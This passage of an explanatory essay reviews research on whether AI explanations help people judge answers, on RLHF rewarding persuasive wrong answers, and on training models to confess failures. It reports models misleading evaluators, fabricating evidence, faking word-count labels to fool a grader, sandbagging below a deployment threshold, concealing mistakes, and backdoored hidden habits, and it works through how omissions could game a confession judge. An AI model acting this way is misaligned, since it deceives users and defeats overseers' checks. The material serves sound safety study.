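| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 | 65% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 | 62% |

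The group that read both sides had the highest ratio, but even they were only 1.44 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. With half of the answers right, an answer they accepted had a 59% chance of being right, compared with 53% in the group that saw only the answer.

Palod and colleagues' table shows that reasoning and one-sided explanations both persuaded people to accept more answers, but also helped them a little in telling right answers from wrong ones. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The paper therefore overstates its results when it calls both "persuasive but not informative" because they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right.

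The paper's own measure of *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, supports the same conclusion. The paper describes false trust as very high with one-sided explanations, at 43.9%, but every kind of explanation lowered it from the 47.3% measured with no explanation. A footnote attributes this higher rate to participants' limited knowledge.

The two-sided explanation had a different effect from the others. Participants who read it accepted 57.3% of answers, the same share as those who saw only the answer, but they accepted more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones. This helps when accepting a wrong answer would be harmful. However, total accuracy was 60.4% with both the two-sided explanation and the full reasoning, and rejections were slightly more likely to be correct after the full reasoning.

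The sample is too small to show whether these differences are real. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so its margin of error is about 10 points either way, and larger once we account for each person making several judgements. If participants who saw the full reasoning had accepted just three fewer wrong answers, their ratio would have been the highest in the table.

### Arguments on both sides when the model is usually right

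Half of the answers in that experiment were wrong, so extra scepticism did participants little harm. Most people use models that are right more often. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with help from an OpenAI model from 2023. The researchers told them the model was usually correct, and its answer was right on three of the four questions. Before chatting with the model, half of the participants read an argument it had written for each of the two options.

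Participants who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. They got 73% of all questions right, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference in improvement was not significant. Their stated probabilities were less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329. Participants as a whole got 71% right, less than the 75% they would have got by always accepting the model's answer.

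A rough calculation shows that the two studies are compatible. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and people accept its answers at the rates Palod and colleagues found. They would judge 64% of the answers correctly after reading both sides and 68% after reading the full reasoning. In practice, people who knew how good the model was would probably accept more of its answers. But a method that helps people reject wrong answers also makes them reject some right ones, which lowers their accuracy more when the model is better.

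### Feeling that an explanation helped

Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, which a model had written independently of how the answer was produced. The figure was only 56.5% for the full reasoning, although that text at least came before the answer.

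When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged 55.8% of answers correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Participants evidently treated a feeling of understanding as a reason to accept the answer, but that feeling was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. They judged more accurately when confused, perhaps because unclear reasoning more often accompanied wrong answers.

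Participants' knowledge also mattered. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, people who saw only the model's answer did best, with 80% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for people who read both sides. Among those who thought they could solve the problem with more time, people who read both sides did better than people who saw only the answer, at 64.0% versus 47.4%. These subgroups are small, but it makes sense that arguments help most when readers can assess them but don't already know the answer.

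Longer explanations can also make people more confident in a model's answers. In one experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people estimated the probability that a model's answers were right. The researchers varied how sure the model sounded and how long its explanation was. For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the typical short one had 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

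People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the phrase, both close to the 0.5 expected from random confidence. The models' internal probabilities did much better, at about 0.75 to 0.78, so the models had useful information that their ordinary explanations didn't convey.

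A few words can give the reader some of that information. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model that wrote "I am not sure" when its internal probability was low and "I am sure" when it was high, by keeping only the judgements where the wording happened to match the probability. People's confidence then followed the model's accuracy more closely, but they didn't answer more of the questions correctly themselves, since they could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing a better one.

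People can also misjudge which explanations help them spot errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people look for errors planted in GPT-5's reasoning, which was presented in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in 7.7% of sound explanations. With a plan followed by its execution, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. Yet slightly more people preferred the format with a plan (26%) than plain step-by-step reasoning (22%).

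That gap in preference is only two people, and each format had at most 50 judgements, divided between faulty and sound reasoning. The mismatch is clearer for a third format, which splits a problem into smaller ones. More participants chose it than any other as the best for locating errors, and it did well at that (90.5%), but it also had the highest rate of false alarms (20.8%).

### Sources and contradictions

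Readers need something to check an explanation against. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people yes-or-no and either-or questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so that participants would need help. The ratios in the table are again calculated from the published rates.

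| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

Two of the ratios are below 1 because the wrong answers to these questions sounded more plausible than the right ones. So when Theta gave only an answer or an explanation, a participant's agreement was slight evidence that Theta was wrong. The explanation increased agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5, much as in the exam experiment. Participants rated Theta's justifications 5.52 out of 7 when the explained answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

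Explanations also made participants less inclined to ask follow-up questions. Without an explanation or sources, they said they would follow up on 71% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. With an explanation, both figures were about 28%. If the same happens in ordinary use, a convincing explanation could keep people from asking the question that would have exposed an error.

Sources alone lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised it with right ones by 6. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link, and some wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. The links in this study were real and mostly accurate, which users can't assume of the links a model gives them. Looking answers up online doesn't reliably help either. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who did so became more confident in a model's answers even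 when the answers were wrong.

Contradictions are easier to use because readers can find them without checking another source. Theta's explanation of one wrong answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, a share of about half. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, which appeared in 3 of the 12 explanations of wrong answers, so something else about those three questions may account for part of the difference.

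A user talking with a model can look for contradictions in what it says. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which a participant ended up right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model simply switched to the right answer. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer by asking in different ways, or both.

### What training on approval rewards

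Training may be part of the reason that models give convincing wrong answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs or choose between them. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Being right is a good way to earn a high score when people can check the answer, but when they can't, an answer that only looks right scores just as well, so training favours whatever makes answers look right.

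In an early study with human evaluators, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and its supporting argument, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs.

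| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. On passages with the task-specific reward, the readers' judgements were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one case, it made up economic statistics, and a reader cited them as the reason for agreeing. Many of the faulty programs passed every test the students wrote.

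The passage results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model received no passages. As a result, the language model couldn't learn to answer correctly and its answers couldn't be scored for correctness, which left almost nothing to learn except persuasion. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

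They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore can't explain all of the original result. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They report that Wen's team defends the limited information as realistic because human raters often can't check everything either.

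That defence has some force, but it narrows what the experiment shows. Wen and colleagues presented their result as a by-product of standard training, but it is better evidence about cases where whatever gives the reward cannot check the answer. The programming result is less affected, because the code truncated only about a third of the problems, but nobody has rerun that experiment with the truncation fixed. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

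The incentive to invent claims can be strong when a model is rewarded only for persuading. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey, rewarding them for how far they moved a juror towards conviction. Against a stubborn juror, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models were also worse at recognising these claims as false when asked whether they were true. A model trained this way may therefore invent more without being able to report it.

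The jurors were models too, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have believed the fabrications. Logical argument also tended to go with a larger change in the juror's belief, but the reward didn't favour it over fabrication. Wei and colleagues got the best compromise by telling the model which strategies were acceptable, training it on some honest examples and penalising dishonest tactics.

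Training on what persuades people does not always make a model more persuasive. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, measured how much 835 people changed their views on ten divisive issues after reading texts by differently trained models. Training a small model to imitate persuasive arguments made it more persuasive. Then training it to favour the more persuasive of two arguments added almost nothing. The study measured political opinions, which have no answer key, and its method differed from the one Wen and colleagues used.

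### From answers to past errors

All of these experiments concern explanations of answers that people had not yet judged. None of them had a model explain an error its user already knew about and then measured which of the model's later answers the user accepted. The difference matters because a one-sided explanation supports the answer in front of the reader, whereas an account of an error acknowledges that an answer was wrong and may show the reader where to check next.

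Some of these findings probably also apply to explanations of past errors. A longer explanation is likely to make people more confident that the model has understood its mistake, whether or not it has, and feeling that they understand may discourage them from asking more. Contradictions should still help people spot a wrong explanation. If the chatbot attributed its answer of 81 days to counting both end dates, but its working gave April 31 days, an attentive user could notice the mismatch.

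Training could reward models more for sounding convincing when they explain their errors, because those explanations are harder to check than answers. A rater can look up the number of days between two dates but can't see why the model miscounted them. Raters may therefore reward little besides how insightful an explanation sounds, although none of these studies tests that.

The missing experiment would use real errors by a model whose accuracy is known. Every participant would see a wrong answer and its correction. One group would see nothing more, a second would also read the model's explanation of the error, a third would read an equally fluent explanation of a different error, and a fourth would read the model's explanation along with reasons to doubt it. Participants would then judge new answers from the same model without knowing which were right. Some of the wrong answers would repeat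 the original fault.

If a model's explanation of its past error only persuades, people who read it will accept more answers than people who saw just the correction, but the ratio of right to wrong answers they accept will be about the same. If the explanation informs them, that ratio will be higher, especially on questions where the model could make the same error again. An explanation of a different error should then help less. If it helps just as much, readers are responding to the explanation's fluency rather than to what it says about the error.

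## Models trained to confess their failures

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of the company's reasoning models, to write a *confession* after its answer, reporting whether the answer followed its instructions. OpenAI rewarded the confession only for honesty, not for sounding good.

### A separate report with a separate reward

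The model first answers the user as usual. A system message then asks it for a report on that answer. The report first lists everything the answer should have achieved, including instructions the user only implied. For each item, the model judges whether the answer complied and gives its evidence. The report ends with any uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.

During training, a separate reward model scores the confession on how complete its list is, how accurate its analysis is and how well it covers uncertainties. The main answer has its own reward for qualities such as correctness, style and helpfulness, which the confession cannot change. Suppose a model cheats on a programming test, the grader misses it, and the answer earns 1 point. An honest confession then earns another point. A false confession also earns a point if the reward model accepts it, and nothing if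 it doesn't. If a single score covered both the answer and the confession, the model could lose its first point by admitting that it cheated.

This protection applies only to the reward in training. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that confessions may lose their value if developers use them to train away bad behaviour, because penalising what a model confesses favours models that hide their faults as well as models that have none.

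In OpenAI's main example, a user asks for a letter from a famous chef who is trying a new sport. The sentences must alternate between 12 and 18 words. In its hidden reasoning, the model noted that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if it had counted. The third sentence is labeled 12 but has 20 words in OpenAI's English translation, although the original may differ by a few.

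In its confession, the model marked the description of the sport as done and quoted the relevant sentence. It marked the word counts as failed, noting that the first sentence didn't seem to have 12 words, which anyone can check. OpenAI treats the labels as a trick to fool the grader and credits the model with admitting it. But in OpenAI's published paraphrase, the confession mentions the labels only as part of a failed attempt, and the model doesn't admit that it tried to make the word counts look right.

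### How many failures go unconfessed

OpenAI ran the model on tests designed to make it invent facts, cheat, disobey instructions or *scheme* (covertly pursue a goal). Averaged over the tests, the model failed to comply and then did not confess in 4.4% of all responses.

Quartz, a business news site, describes this as how often the model fails to confess when it breaks the rules. That would mean it confessed to more than 95% of its failures. By OpenAI's definition, however, 4.4% is the share of *all* cases in which the model both failed and kept quiet. A model that failed in 4.4% of cases and never confessed would get the same figure. The rate among actual failures is

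share of failures unconfessed = share of all cases with an unconfessed failure ÷ share of all cases with a failure

| Cases in which the model failed | Failures it did not confess |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 80% | 6% |

OpenAI chose tests that would make the model misbehave, so failures were probably common and the lower rows may be closer to the truth, but the 4.4% figure alone isn't enough to confirm this. An average also hides differences between tests. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the model confessed to nearly 90% of its violations in some of the hacking tests, so it missed slightly more than 10%.

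Training does not account for all of these confessions. A chart in the Center for AI Safety's article compares the violations GPT-5 volunteered in its main answer with those it confessed afterwards. GPT-5 would probably confess more violations than it volunteered even without training, because the system message includes a request to check its work.

### Why honesty may be the easiest option

A model that learns to fool the judge of its answers might also learn to fool the judge of its confessions. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is less likely because telling the truth is easier than constructing a lie. They imagine a programming task so hard that a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling them, so cheating earns more reward. Once the model has cheated, it can easily show how.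 Even an unreliable judge that believes false denials half the time will therefore reward honesty more than lying, as long as it believes true admissions more often than that.

Admissions are also easier to check than answers, because the judge only has to look at the fault the model has pointed out. It doesn't need to know in advance whether the answer complied, so OpenAI can use this training on ordinary tasks without building special ones with known faults.

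To test the argument, the researchers deliberately used a weak model to judge both answers and confessions. The tasks required certain word counts, and the judge was bad at counting. During training, the model learned to fool the judge with labels like those in the chef's letter. The judge's scores for the answers rose, while a stronger evaluator found that the answers were getting worse. Over the same period, the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. Barak and colleagues report that accuracy was also high when the model had met the word counts, which would not be the case if it simply confessed after every answer.

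Word counts support the argument unusually well, because a judge that can't count the words in a whole letter may still be able to count those in one sentence. Critics of the method worry more about omissions. If a confession mentions no fault, the judge has to search the whole answer for one, which is as hard as grading the answer. When a fault is subtle, hiding it may earn the model more reward than admitting it.

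Suppose the judge notices an omitted fault 1% of the time and wrongly rejects a true but complicated admission 5% of the time. If an accepted confession earns 1 point and a rejected one earns nothing, the model averages 0.99 points when it omits the fault and 0.95 when it admits it. The model would then learn to omit such faults, and the judge would still accept 99% of the confessions that omit them.

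The developers' answer is to strengthen the judge, for example by giving it more computing time than the model had, and to penalise omissions heavily. In this example, honesty scores higher if the model loses more than 4 points for each omission the judge catches. If the judge caught only 0.1% of omissions, the penalty would have to exceed 49 points, and if it caught none, no penalty would be enough. But a model can't reliably predict which omissions the judge will miss, so it may learn to make a habit of mentioning every doubtful decision. It can flag a hard case even when it can't resolve it. It is still unknown whether such a habit would extend to faults that no judge catches in training.

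### Mistakes the model doesn't notice

OpenAI reports that when the model failed and did not confess, it had almost always misinterpreted an ambiguous instruction or failed to detect its mistake. Deliberate concealment was rare. This is encouraging for anyone worried about deception, but less so for a user who wants to know which answers are wrong, because confessions work best for faults the model can detect and worst for honest mistakes. The chatbot that counted 81 days would probably have listed "give the number of days between the two dates" among its instructions and reported that it had complied.

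Suppose a model answers 1,000 date questions and gets 100 wrong. It guessed without counting on 20 of these and confesses to 19 of them. It miscounted without noticing on the other 80 and confesses to 4. If it never confesses to a right answer, all 23 confessions identify errors, but 77 of the 977 answers without a confession are still wrong. That is an error rate of 7.9%, not much lower than the 10% for all 1,000 answers.

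Agents that take actions may have more to confess. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data. A model that hides a mistake has usually recognised it, so a confession has a fair chance of revealing it. Replit's agent broke a code freeze that Lemkin had announced repeatedly, and a confession lists explicit instructions of this kind. But if the agent's false claim about rollback came from missing documentation, as Replit's chief executive suggested, a confession would probably have repeated the claim.

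Barak and colleagues later examined a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. They used another model to sort the confessions by whether each one reported the bad behaviour as a failure to follow an instruction, mentioned it elsewhere, expressed doubt about it, ignored it or denied it. Training made the model more likely to report a definite failure in cases where it had misbehaved but had previously been unsure. Training changed little in cases where the model had not misbehaved, and the model had seldom confessed in those cases even before training.

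On one test, results got worse after training, with fewer confessions counting as full admissions. The test checked for *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing badly, in a setting where the model learns that its developer won't deploy it if it scores above 50%. Barak and colleagues read the missed cases and found that most were borderline. The model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it did so to stay below the threshold.

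That omission matters for explanations of errors, because the model reported what it had done but not why. In a related test, researchers used a second model, called a monitor, to look for signs that a hint or bias had influenced an answer. In many cases, the monitor did worse when given the model's confession than when given its written reasoning. Barak and colleagues consider these tests a poor match for confessions because they designed confessions to report broken instructions. They also acknowledge that a model might answer honestly about the faults it is asked about but never mention those nobody thought to ask about.

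OpenAI found that confessions worked even when the model answered without written reasoning. Barak and colleagues had not yet tested whether a model reports faults more accurately in its own answers than in another model's, so it is unclear how much a model's access to its own internal states helps.

### Confessing to faults that aren't there

Confessions are useful only if models seldom admit to things they haven't done. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) measured how often models without confession training make such false admissions. They asked three models 40 questions about each of four bad habits that nobody had deliberately trained into them, including inventing citations and promoting themselves over rival models.

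Llama-3.3-70B falsely admitted to each of three habits in 20% of the questions and to the fourth in 17.5%. Two newer Qwen models did so in 0% to 2.5%. Some of Llama's admissions may be partly true, since ordinary models sometimes invent citations, but the questions were about doing so *deliberately*.

If a model with one of these habits admitted it 80% of the time, and a model without the habit falsely admitted it at Llama's rate of 20%, an admission would be 4 times as likely from the model with the habit. With a false admission rate of 2.5%, it would be 32 times as likely. A confession can therefore be strong evidence from one model and weak evidence from another, even if both admit real habits equally often.

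Llama's answers also depended on the wording. It answered yes to a question about a "hidden objective" and no to one about a "secret objective". Cooney and colleagues put the same questions to a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to have a hidden objective, and it gave the same two answers, so neither question distinguished the two models. The trained version also falsely claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world.

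Llama-3.3-70B is an older model, and rankings that Cooney and colleagues cite place it below much smaller recent ones. The Qwen results suggest that false confessions needn't be common. They also show why a developer has to measure false confessions for each model, by asking about faults the model doesn't have.

### Whether honesty carries over

A model trained to admit one kind of fault may or may not admit others. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. The model answered correctly in half of them and incorrectly in the rest. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. A model that always admitted to an error would therefore have been wrong half the time.

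They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights although these cost far more, and told it to keep the objective secret. When asked directly, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having one. The retrained model almost always admitted it, with an average F1 score of 0.98, and falsely admitted to a hidden objective in only 0–1% of cases. Even at 1%, an admission would be nearly 100 times as likely from an agent with a hidden objective as from one without.

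This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's that training can reduce lying. OpenAI's tests provoked bad answers, but its model rarely tried to mislead in its confessions, so there was little lying for the training to remove. Here the original model lied every time, and it lied less often after training on simple factual errors.

However, the hidden objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to report something it could read, which is very different from finding a mistake it hasn't noticed. It admitted to the objective whether or not it had managed to carry it out. Multiple-choice questions got more admissions than opening with "What is your secret objective?". Li and colleagues found that the training did not significantly change how often the model achieved its hidden objectives or escaped detection.

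In an experiment reported on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, this kind of honesty carried over less well. Researchers got open models to lie in 12 settings, then trained the same models to answer "did you lie?". AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, where larger models without this training often did better.

Developers may also want a model to report habits it picked up during training, which may not show in any one conversation. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tests a method for this on eight versions of a small open model. Seven had a hidden habit, such as replying in French after a trigger or adding poisonous ingredients to fish recipes. The method compares the model's activations on the examples used to train the habit with its activations on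 ordinary prompts. It then trains a small add-on that keeps the difference active while the model describes itself.

Kutsyk and Zieliński asked each version 100 general questions about its behaviour, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five replies described the right behaviour. The average success rate was 66%, compared with 39% for an earlier method that uses the same add-on for every model. But 29% of all replies described the wrong distinctive habit, compared with 59% for the earlier method. An auditor with time to test each lead could use these replies, but a user with only one reply could not.

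The reports seem to reflect what the model has learned, not merely the examples it has seen. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested one version at several points while it was learning to switch to French. The success rate was at most 8% while the habit was weak and above 50% once it was strong. When Dietz and colleagues activated their trained reviewer in an empty conversation, it often listed the specific faults that the model had learned, although they had never trained it to do so. They caution that some of the reviewer's success may come from shortcuts in its training data.

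### Confessions and ordinary accounts

The account the PocketOS agent wrote for Crane looks a lot like a trained confession, since it lists rules and admits to breaking them. The important differences are in how the two are produced.

| | Account after a complaint | Confession |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks for it | A user who has usually found the error already | A system message, which can follow any answer |
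| What the model has to find | A reason for a known error | Any instruction the answer failed to meet |
| What training rewards | Usually overall quality, including what people prefer | Honesty about the answer |
| Known error rates | Rarely any | Missed and false confessions on a set of tests |

The last row shows the main advantage of confessions for judging reliability. OpenAI requested confessions after good answers as well as bad ones, so it could count both missed failures and false alarms. Nobody has done this for the PocketOS agent, so we don't know how often it would have produced a similar list after a session where nothing went wrong.

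A confession concerns one answer, and a model that accurately confessed every failure could still fail half its tasks. Its user would know which answers to discard but would still need another way to get the work done. OpenAI describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not to prevent it.

How often a model admits failure can depend largely on chance when training doesn't reward honesty. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that already reported many of its failures. They trained it in 20 separate runs on puzzles that require combining four numbers to reach a target, and rewarded only correct solutions. The models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. They falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of failures.

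Feng and colleagues found that admission rates ranged from 19% to 85% even when they kept the data and random seed the same and changed only how the computer divided up its calculations, which slightly alters the rounding of numbers. Two models could therefore be about equally good at the puzzles while one admitted most of its failures and the other very few. A user who chose the model that admitted more would learn about more of its failures but would have little reason to expect fewer of them.

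These were small models on a narrow task, and accuracy also varied more in the larger models that Feng and colleagues tried. In another experiment, they trained models to use the phrase "Thanks for the question" without specifying when, and its frequency after further training ranged from 0% to 90%. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly after further training. Admissions of failure might likewise become more consistent if training specified when to make them, as confession training does.
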